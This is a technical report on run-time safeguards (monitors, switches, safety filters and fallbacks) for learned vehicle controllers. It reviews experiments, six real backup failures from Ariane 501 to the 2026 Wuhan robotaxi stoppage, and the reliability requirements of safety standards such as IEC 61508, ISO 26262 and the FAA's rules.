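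The trained switch and a switch that calculates which states the vehicle could reach each ran in 100 random simulated scenarios per task. In a car-following task, the trained switch left the untrusted controller in charge 65% of the time, compared with 20% for the calculating switch. In a task where one aircraft follows another past obstacles, the shares were 89% and 48%. The trained switch did worse on two other tasks with obstacles, at 53% against 78% and 47% against 54%. Neither switch allowed a safety violation.

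The extra use adds a risk that these percentages don't measure. Past the 22.5 m line, nothing can save the shuttle if its learned controller fails to turn, so the trained switch relies on the component whose failures the safeguard is meant to catch. The safety proof also covers only the best possible switching policy, which the trained network evidently hadn't found on the two tasks where it lost. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 100 scenarios without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3% per scenario, and a rate near 3% would be far too high for a bus.

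A filter avoids part of this drawback because the learned controller still determines everything except the correction. But a filter can't make up for a fallback with a small recoverable set. The shuttle's filter would also brake for the wall, because its margin is calculated as if braking were the only way to avoid a collision. Miller and colleagues add that filters are designed to make the smallest change, which leaves no room for other goals, such as saving fuel. The smallest change now may also lead to larger ones later. Hobbs and colleagues mention measuring the deviation over time instead of one command at a time.

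### A safety layer can hide a bad controller

The robot results also show how a safety layer can hide a bad controller. On its own, the undertrained learned controller strayed more than three times as far from the path on average as the good one. With Simplex, their average distances on the square track were 0.182 m and 0.198 m, and their speeds were almost the same. An operator who watched only these averages could have replaced the good controller with the bad one and seen little change. The largest distance from the path and the results on the curved track would have revealed the difference.

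A filter could make the change even harder to notice because it avoids the sudden braking that passengers complain about. Suppose the shuttle's learned controller gradually starts braking later, so that demands rise from one per 10,000 hours to one per 100 hours. If the filter fails on 1% of demands, the harm rate rises from one event per million hours to one per 10,000 hours. The original shuttle would have the same harm rate with no safeguard, but the ride may feel no different from before.

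Training with a safety layer can produce a bad controller. Phan and colleagues used two methods to train neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum, with a million training steps each. In one, the safety layer replaced every unrecoverable command with the fallback's command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own rejected command, which carried a large penalty, and the fallback then ended the attempt safely.

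The researchers tested the networks without the safety layer from 1,000 starting points and stopped a run at the first unrecoverable command. The networks that had learned from replacements failed every time, after an average of about 15 of the 500 steps, while those that had learned from penalties completed every run. The result was the same with two training algorithms, and when bad commands were replaced with random safe ones instead of the fallback's.

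A likely explanation is that the first group never experienced the consequences of their own mistakes, because the training record contained a good command whenever a network proposed a bad one. The result is strong evidence that training can make a controller depend on its safety layer, at least on this simple task. It doesn't show that every safety layer has this effect, because the successful networks also trained with one. Apart from the record, the two methods also differed in that one continued each attempt after a correction and the other ended it. The safety layer replaced whole commands, so a filter that makes small corrections might cause more or less dependence.

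### When the safety layer is at fault

A safety layer can also cause accidents. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues built a switch for one-tenth-scale racing cars (*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, 2022). In each cycle, it calculates every position the car could reach in the next second under the current command. If any of these positions overlaps an obstacle or another car's predicted path, a slower controller takes over.

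In simulation, a controller that followed the centre line crashed in every run in some settings without the switch, but never crashed with it. The switch also helped a neural network that steered from camera images, but not reliably. In one setting with obstacles and a speed of 1 m/s, the network collided in 40% of runs with the switch, down from 100% without it. A third controller, designed to steer towards gaps, had no collisions at 0.5 m/s without the switch, but with the switch it crashed in every run in the races with fewer cars.

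Each setting had only five runs, but an increase from no crashes to five is unlikely to be chance. The safety controller never drove faster than 0.3 m/s while the other cars were set to 0.5 m/s, so one of them may have hit the slower car from behind. That would not explain the absence of crashes in the races with more cars. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the safety controller was imperfect and that they had not verified it.

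Making the switch look further ahead removed the collisions in later tests, but the safety controller then drove much more of the time. Allowing for errors in the car's model had a similar effect. The neural network drove 80% of the time with no allowance and 56% with an allowance of 25% for each parameter. When the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, an allowance of 45% meant the network drove less than 2% of the time. Nesti and colleagues faced the same trade-off with their rover, and kept its side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 m wide.

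The analysis behind a safety layer can also be wrong. Jäger and colleagues ran nearly 1.2 million simulations of their fallback and concluded that the robot would stay within 0.681 m of the path after a takeover. But the square track had sharper corners than the simulations covered, so the robot strayed up to 0.936 m, just within the 1 m limit.

These faults matter more in a filter because it affects every command. Suppose a filter developed faults as often as the shuttle's monitor, once per 100,000 hours, and one in ten immediately made it send a dangerous command, such as releasing the brakes at a red light. If each dangerous command caused harm, the filter would add 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour, twice as many as the monitor's hidden faults cause when it is tested every 1,000 hours. Regular testing would hardly help, because such a fault would cause harm before a test could find it.

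None of these experiments compares a switch and a filter on the same task with the same learned controller. The case for filtering is therefore based mostly on the mathematics and on how quickly some faults show up, and the measured drawbacks come mostly from experiments with switches.

### Keeping a filter in check

Engineers can detect that a controller is getting worse by recording every correction, the difference between *u*_L and *u*_F. Suppose the shuttle makes 20 stops an hour and the filter corrects one in 1,000. One bus would then record about seven corrections a month, and a fleet of 4,000 would record nearly 1,000 a day. If the rate doubled, the fleet's operator would know within a day, long before an accident. A switch on a single bus is triggered too rarely to give such a warning. Recording the size of the corrections also helps, because a controller that needs more braking each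 month is getting worse even if the number of corrections stays the same.

The log contains only the corrections that the filter made. If the filter and the learned controller both fail to detect a pedestrian, the log shows no correction. A sudden fall in corrections could therefore mean that the controller is driving better or that the filter is broken, and the operator should investigate it as carefully as a rise.

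To keep the learned controller from depending on the filter, engineers can turn the filter off for some training runs in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. The controller then learns from the results of its own commands. On a real vehicle the filter has to stay on, but the training record can still include the rejected command and a penalty, as it did for the successful pendulum networks. After each retraining, engineers should also test the controller alone in simulation, as Phan and colleagues did, because a test with the filter on measures only how the two perform together.

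Limiting what the filter can do reduces the harm its faults can cause. The shuttle's filter only needs to slow the vehicle down, so a separate check of a few lines of code could reject any output with more acceleration than the learned controller commanded. This would catch the fault where the filter releases the brakes at a red light. Such a check is harder to write for steering because neither direction is always the safe one.

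The designer could also cap the filter's braking at 2.5 m/s² and leave emergency stops to a switch. If the filter falsely detected an obstacle, the worst result would be a comfortable stop. If the obstacle were real and the learned controller kept commanding a constant speed, the filter would start braking 37.5 m away and reach its cap at about 26 m. The switch would take over at 12.3 m, when the shuttle was travelling at 11.1 m/s instead of 15. The emergency stop would be shorter, and the gentle braking before it would give standing passengers about two seconds' warning.

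## What happened when real backups were needed?

The six cases here, all from real operation, range from a rocket lost in 1996 to a fleet of robotaxis that stopped in traffic in 2026.

### A running backup with the same error

The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One sent data to the main computer while the other ran as a hot standby.

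The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the first flight to a routine that aligned the inertial reference units before launch. The routine served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds. Ariane 4 had needed it to keep running so that a late hold in the countdown wouldn't force a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its designers kept the routine.

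One of the routine's results depended on horizontal velocity, and the software converted it into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew too large to convert. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of such errors and protected four, but they left the other three, including this one, unprotected to limit the load on the processor.

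The specification required each unit to shut down after any error of this kind. The standby unit shut down 36.7 seconds into the launch sequence, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to an extreme angle to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke up.

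Neither unit was broken. The board found that the designers had prepared mainly for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to shut down a faulty unit and rely on its twin. In the beta-factor model, *β* for this error was close to 1. Running the standby continuously exposed the error in flight, but only a twentieth of a second before the active unit failed too. A cold standby would have been no better, because there was no time to align it.

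The case is also evidence against running unneeded software, because the routine that caused the shutdown should have been off. The board recommended that no software function run in flight unless it is needed, and that sensors keep sending their best estimate after an error instead of sending nothing.

The unit would have passed any number of tests with Ariane 4 flight paths, but a more realistic ground test would have found the problem. Engineers could have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 launch while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Nobody did, partly because the unit's specification didn't include the new rocket's flight path. The project had also planned to use the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead.

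### A dead sensor that came back

The Boeing 777 has a unit that supplies its flight computers with airspeed and motion data. The unit contains six accelerometers and can keep working after one of them fails. *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains how this redundancy went wrong on a Malaysia Airlines flight on 1 August 2005:

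1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began to give high readings. Most failed accelerometers read zero.
2. The unit stopped using it, and the aircraft's maintenance computer recorded the fault.
3. The unit restarted each time the aircraft's electrical system did, but its software never checked that record.
4. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed during a climb. The software correctly excluded it but let accelerometer 5 back into the calculations.

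The crew saw simultaneous warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and too slowly. The aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet, while its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot, and the crew returned to Perth and landed safely. They had no checklist for unreliable airspeed, because the designers had meant the unit's redundancy to prevent that situation.

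The aircraft had detected and recorded the accelerometer's failure, so it was not a latent fault, but nobody had to repair it. Boeing told the investigators that airlines could leave the unit in place until a second failure in the same group of parts, and that replacing it sooner was an economic decision. The latent fault was in the software. Every version contained it, although other functions in one early version suppressed its effect until an update in December 1998 exposed it again. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper about this flight in NASA's archive, uses the term "failure masking" in its title for the wider problem that systems which tolerate faults well can also hide them.

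The ATSB concluded that another safeguard did prevent a more severe upset. The flight computer compared the unit's acceleration values with those from a separate backup unit and used a middle value for some of them. Analysis during development had suggested that the unit could never produce outputs bad enough to require this comparison, but Boeing kept it.

The accelerometers already ran on every flight, so running them constantly couldn't have revealed the software error. Revealing it required a test in which one accelerometer failed with a high reading, the unit restarted, and then a second accelerometer failed. No certification test combined all three. With six accelerometers, there are 30 ordered pairs of first and second failures. If each failed accelerometer can read high or zero, and the unit may or may not restart between failures, there are 240 cases, few enough for an automated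 test rig. After the incident, the manufacturer tested its corrected software by making several parts fail and then restarting the unit.

### Emergency braking that Uber had turned off

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines three possible protections: emergency braking by Uber's own software, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, and the human operator in the driver's seat.

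| Time before impact | Uber's software | Operator | Volvo's system, in later simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down | Not yet reacting |
| 2.5 s | Classifies her as a bicycle travelling in the next lane | Looking down | Would have sounded a warning |
| 1.4 s | Has a plan to steer around an unknown object | Looking down | Would have started braking |
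| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 s later | Would have been braking |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Starts steering at 0.02 s | Would have been braking |

Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

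The one-second pause was meant to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and the operator got no signal that it had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not if it could only reduce the speed of impact.

Removing the pause alone would have had a limited effect. Uber's software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. Over 1.2 seconds, this would have cut the 39 mph impact speed by roughly 8 mph. Earlier errors in classifying and tracking the woman had used up most of the available time.

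Volvo's emergency braking system was active whenever a person drove the car, but it turned off automatically when Uber's system took control. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands. The emergency braking would therefore have worked in a routine test with a person driving, and only a test in autonomous mode would have shown that it was unavailable.

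Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the car slowed down enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The real car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could prevent or soften such a collision. However, a test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, gives the result some independent support. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

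Leaving the factory system on would probably have prevented the death or at least reduced the force of the impact, so of the six cases, this one best supports keeping a safeguard running. There were real technical obstacles, but Uber addressed them before it resumed testing in December 2018 by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority.

The operator was the last backup. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The example shuttle's monitor, by contrast, is out of action 0.5% of the time when a mechanic tests it every 1,000 hours. The comparison is rough because a driver can look up from a short glance in time to act, but her glance before the crash lasted about five seconds. In a police test on the same road at night, an officer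 could see a person in dark clothing from 637 feet away, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber had reasons to expect this kind of failure. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had used phones against its rules, although it seldom reviewed the footage from its cameras. It also cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, but uneventful trips didn't test whether she was watching the road. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

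### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. Cruise later hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision.

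The robotaxi hit the woman and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She was severely injured but survived. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three errors that Exponent identified: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Without those errors, it would have made an emergency stop instead of continuing.

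The fallback here was running and in control of the car, but it carried out the wrong manoeuvre. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because a car stopped in the lane can cause another crash. The choice between pulling over and staying put depended on the car's assessment of the collision, and a collision can leave a person where the sensors can't detect them. Running the software for longer would not have helped, but a test with a dummy trapped under the car might have exposed the problem if somebody had thought of it.

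A safer rule would keep the shuttle still after any contact until a sensor or a person confirms that nobody is underneath. Failing to detect a pedestrian would not count as confirmation. Under this rule, the shuttle would block lanes more often, and more people would be needed to answer calls for help.

Most of the public evidence on Cruise comes from an investigation the company commissioned. Koopman (2024), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his analysis on the same investigation and notes that its technical part is redacted.

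### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. Fortune (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally request confirmation before crossing. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a human answers these requests. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many requested confirmation at about the same time, which created a backlog. Waymo says the delays contributed to congestion on already overloaded streets.

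The human backup was on and working, but overloaded. Suppose ten people answer requests from the 4,000 shuttles in the example fleet, and each request takes a minute. They can handle 600 an hour, which is plenty if the fleet normally makes 400. If a power cut makes 1,000 shuttles ask at once, clearing those requests takes 100 minutes, even if no other shuttle needs help. Staffing planners can't foresee this backlog from the average demand rate, which assumes that each vehicle's demands are independent of the others'. Answering hundreds of routine requests a day also doesn't give staff practice at handling 1,000 at once.

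A delayed answer can also create more demands on remote staff. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the staff treat each car as a separate problem.

Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park so that the cars could return to their depots in waves. Waymo later announced a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. That should reduce the number of requests, which seems more practical than keeping hundreds of people on standby for a rare blackout. The update would not help with other kinds of citywide problems.

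### A hundred cars stopped in traffic

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan. Reuters (2026) cited a traffic police officer's estimate of 100 or more. Apollo Go had over 1,000 vehicles in the city in late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), so perhaps one in ten stopped.

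Some of the robotaxis stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries. The doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into the traffic. According to AP, one passenger told Chinese media that a screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came.

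The best account of the cause comes from the police, who blamed a "system failure" without explaining it. An officer at the scene said that signals to about 100 robotaxis in his area had been cut off simultaneously, according to Financial News (2026). This makes a shared cause far more likely than 100 separate breakdowns, but the loss of signals could have caused the failure or resulted from it. Cheng (2026) reported on 3 April in *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* that the exact cause was still under investigation.

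It is therefore unclear whether the fallback failed. If the cars were programmed to stop when they lost contact with a central service, the fallback may have worked as designed. According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page, the suspected failure triggered safety stops, but the summary is weak evidence. If the cars were instead supposed to pull over and couldn't, the same fault disabled both their normal driving and their fallback.

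In either case, stopping was a poor fallback on a fast road, and the risk grows the longer the car stays there. Suppose 1,500 cars an hour approach a stationary robotaxi and one driver in 100,000 fails to avoid it. The chance of a collision is 0.025% during a one-minute stop, but about 1.5% during a one-hour stop. If 100 robotaxis each stood on such a road for an hour, one or two collisions would be likely. A fallback that could reach the hard shoulder using only the car's own equipment would reduce this risk. The operator could test it by disconnecting one car at a time on a closed road, then simulate 100 cars losing contact together.

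### Different failures, and the successes nobody reports

The six cases involve different types of failure, so they call for different remedies.

| Case | Condition of the backup | Type of failure | Would constant running have helped? | Test that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | Running | Design error shared with the primary | No | Simulated Ariane 5 flight with the real units |
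| Boeing 777 | Running with a known dead sensor | Software error that appeared after a second sensor failed | No | Two sensor failures with a restart in between |
| Uber | Factory braking disabled, operator distracted | Disabled safeguard and inattentive supervisor | Probably, for the braking | Braking test in autonomous mode, regular review of camera footage |
| Cruise | Running | Wrong manoeuvre | No | Collision that leaves a dummy under the car |
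| San Francisco | Staff on duty | Too many demands at once | No, it needed more capacity or fewer requests | Simulated citywide power cut |
| Wuhan | Unclear | Shared cause, followed by stops in unsafe places | Unclear | Simulated loss of contact with many cars |

Constant running was clearly relevant in only one of the six cases, but these cases can't be used to estimate how often it would help, because they were included for being serious or conspicuous, or because somebody investigated them. A list like this would leave out a monitor that failed to start one morning and kept a bus in its depot, even if that were the most common kind of failure.

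Accident reports also leave out most of the backups that worked. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but the NTSB gives no count of how often the software or the operator responded correctly. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often the safeguards failed when needed. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are a count of successes, which gives no success rate without the number of attempts.

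The ATSB reports that the manufacturer's records contained four other occasions when two accelerometers had failed in a unit of the same type, and none led to a report of bad output. One of the five double failures therefore had a dangerous result, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.5% to 72%. This range assumes that the five units were alike and that someone would have reported any bad output. The nuclear generator figures allow much better estimates because they count successful starts as well as failed ones.

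## What do safety standards require of a rarely used safeguard?

Regulators had approved the Boeing 777 whose failed accelerometer came back into use. Since then, aviation rules on hidden faults have become stricter, and industrial and car standards also set numerical requirements for them. Rules for learned functions are newer, and most require the manufacturer to argue that the system is safe.

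### The one-demand-a-year line in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safeguards by how often the system needs them. In its second edition (2010), a safeguard is in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. A safeguard is in continuous mode if it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, so its failure can cause harm without a separate demand. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and measures them differently for low-demand safeguards than for the rest.

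| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each range excludes its upper end. Multiplying the first column by one demand per 10,000 hours, or roughly one a year, gives the second.

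A monitor that runs all day can still be a low-demand safeguard rather than a continuous-mode one. The shuttle's monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour but receives only 0.44 demands a year, so it is low-demand. A safety filter that could release the brakes at a red light is in continuous mode, because that fault causes harm by itself.

If the shuttle moves to the crowded city centre, where a demand comes every 10 hours, the same monitor is in high-demand mode. The next table shows the hardware calculation for each case. A full assessment would also include the switch, the fallback controller and the brakes.

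| Testing | Original route | City centre |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every 1,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻³, SIL 2 | 10⁻⁵ per hour, no SIL |
| Self-test with 90% coverage, full test every 1,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁴, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁶ per hour, SIL 1 |
| Full test every 10 hours, no self-test | 5 × 10⁻⁵, SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ per hour, no SIL |

Testing the monitor 100 times as often raises it from SIL 2 to SIL 4 on the original route but makes no difference in the city centre. There, the hourly measure for a single channel counts every undetected dangerous fault, on the assumption that a demand will occur before a mechanic finds the fault.

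A monitor's SIL can also change abruptly at the boundary between the modes. Suppose demands came every 4,400 hours of service, just under one a year, with a full test every 1,000 hours. Monitor failures would then lead to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour. If demands came every 4,300 hours instead, that rate would hardly change, but the monitor would drop from SIL 2 to no SIL. This gives an operator a reason to estimate a low demand rate. With a learned controller, that estimate can go out of date whenever the controller is retrained or the route changes.

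Self-tests count only if they are fast enough. For a single channel in high-demand mode, Part 2 of the standard requires either that the system can detect the fault and reach a safe state before the fault could cause harm, or that the self-test runs at least 100 times as often as demands arise. In the city centre, the second option means a test at least every six minutes, which is easy for a test that runs many times a second. In continuous mode, only the first option is allowed, so a self-test would have to detect the filter's brake fault within about a second. For a low-demand safeguard, detection and repair together must fit within the repair time assumed in the designers' calculation.

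The standard also requires more than frequent testing. On its usual route to approval, a single channel of complex electronics can claim no SIL if fewer than 60% of its failures are either harmless or found by self-tests, and at most SIL 2 if that share is between 90% and 99%. The monitor in the last row of the table has no self-test, so it might get no SIL despite its excellent number.

### The share of latent faults in cars

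ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, defines a latent fault more narrowly than this report does. In the 2018 edition, a latent fault is one that can cause harm only in combination with another independent fault, and that neither a safety mechanism detects nor the driver notices within a set time. A failed monitor fits this definition because it harms nobody until something else goes wrong.

Part 5 of the standard limits these faults with the latent-fault metric:

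1 − (rate of latent faults) / (rate of all faults, except those that can cause harm on their own).

The target is at least 60% for ASIL B, 80% for ASIL C and 90% for ASIL D, the strictest level. It is required for ASIL D and recommended for ASIL B and C. ASIL A has no target.

A self-test that finds nine in ten of the dangerous faults in the shuttle's monitor would give the monitor a score of 90% if it were scored alone and only those faults counted. The actual metric covers all the hardware needed to meet a safety goal, so a well-tested part can make up for a badly tested one.

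A percentage also doesn't measure how often faults occur. A monitor that broke ten times as often would keep the same score if its self-test still found 90% of the faults. The standard therefore also limits the total rate of hardware failures that break a safety goal: 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C, and 10⁻⁸ for ASIL D. Suppose the learned controller's computer crashes once per 10,000 hours, and the monitor has the 90% self-test and a full test every 1,000 hours. Crashes while the monitor is dead then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This rate is within the limit for ASIL C but five times the limit for ASIL D, even though the monitor's latent-fault score is good enough for D.

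### One hidden failure plus one more in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers pairs of failures. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA explains that its old rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. The revised section 25.1309 of the rules for large passenger aircraft took effect on 26 September 2024.

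Paragraph (b)(1) still requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. Paragraph (b)(4), which is new, requires designers to eliminate each significant latent failure if practical, and otherwise to minimize the time it can stay hidden. This requirement does not apply if the system would meet the limits for catastrophic and hazardous conditions even with the latent failure present.

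Paragraph (b)(5) deals with catastrophes that need only two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The applicant must show three things:

1. Adding more fault tolerance is impractical.
2. Once any one latent failure has occurred, the average probability that a further failure completes the catastrophe is "remote".
3. The latent failures that could combine with each active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

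*AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article on the FAA's guidance, gives the usual figures as below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for "remote" and below 10⁻⁹ for "extremely improbable".

The shuttle would fail all the numerical limits if it were an airliner and a computer crash with a dead monitor counted as a catastrophe. Without a self-test, the monitor's chance of being dead reaches 1 in 100 just before each 1,000-hour test. The third condition would therefore require a test every 100 hours, or every 200 if assessors used the average chance. A mechanic would have to test the monitor every two hours to make the combined failure extremely improbable.

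No amount of testing the monitor would meet the second condition, because once the monitor has failed, the primary computer still crashes at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the limit. The designers would have to improve the primary computer. If it crashed less than once per 100,000 hours, a monitor with the 90% self-test and a full test every 200 hours would meet all the numerical limits. The second condition stops designers from using a good safeguard to justify a poor primary system, the misuse of run-time assurance that Hobbs and colleagues warn against.

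The rule also makes test intervals legally binding. Paragraph (e) requires applicants to establish the maintenance tasks that prevent these combinations and to list them among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. An IEC 61508 calculation likewise depends on someone doing the full test on time.

The FAA first proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for every significant latent failure between inspections, unless an applicant could show this was impractical. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would apply no matter how many other failures had to occur before anyone was in danger. The FAA then kept the limit in the rule only for catastrophes caused by two failures and moved it into guidance for the other cases.

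These calculations do not cover design errors. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 25.1309-1B*, defines a latent failure as one that is "not detected or annunciated when it occurs". It does not count errors in requirements or design as failures, so the software mistake that put the Boeing 777's dead accelerometer back into use was not a failure. For such mistakes, the FAA relies on development assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors before the system enters service. A learned controller's misjudgement of a scene would probably also count as an error, however often it happened.

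### Standards that allow for learned functions

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft first issued in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes run-time assurance for functions too complex for ordinary certification. It pairs the complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Hobbs and colleagues expect this approach to give autonomous controllers a "near-term certification path", because the primary controller does not have to meet traditional safety standards.

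The applicant still has to work out how fast the monitor must be. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, show how a formal proof can supply part of the answer. In one example, a drone meets another head-on and must move sideways by a distance *D* with acceleration *A*, which takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds. The proof requires the monitor to check more often than that. It also gives the distance at which the takeover must begin:

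*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*)),

where *V* is the top speed of each drone and *τ* is the time between checks. With *D* = 10 m, *A* = 5 m/s² and *V* = 15 m/s, the takeover must begin 73 m away if the monitor checks ten times a second, and 100 m away if it checks once a second. The proof treats the learned controller as a black box with a limited speed. It assumes that the monitor knows where the other drone is, so it does not help with a drone that the sensors miss.

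ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers AI and functional safety across industries. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties that matter and find other methods to show them.
- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

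The technical report separately classifies uses of AI, from making decisions inside a safety function to running fully segregated from it. Its suggested designs include a supervision function that keeps the AI's output within limits, and a switch to a backup without AI. Because the report is only informative, nobody can comply with it. ISO and IEC planned its successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

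In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 and its companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a camera system that can't recognise a pedestrian in fog. Manufacturers must derive safety requirements for the AI, justify their training and test data, and keep checking the system's behaviour in operation. They can choose monitors and redundancy, among other measures. A PAS (publicly available specification) is an interim document that ISO must later renew, replace or withdraw.

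UL 4600, an American standard now in its third edition (2023), instead requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and to have an independent assessor examine it. Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appeared earlier, led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and design questions that the argument must address, including faults in redundant parts, but doesn't set a minimum level of performance for the vehicle. In service, the manufacturer tracks safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to reveal when a claim in the argument is false. If the shuttle's safety case claimed 90% detection coverage, one indicator could be the number of near misses in which the monitor did not trigger.

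### The United Nations regulation

The newest rules also use a safety case. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted requirements for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The requirements appear in two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under separate international agreements.

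Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The United States belongs to the agreement behind the other text. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the US road safety agency NHTSA explains that each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of that text into national law, or to say in writing why it can't.

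Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, described them this way to WP.29, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley's commentary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also notes that the draft global text has no single "bright-line performance metric".

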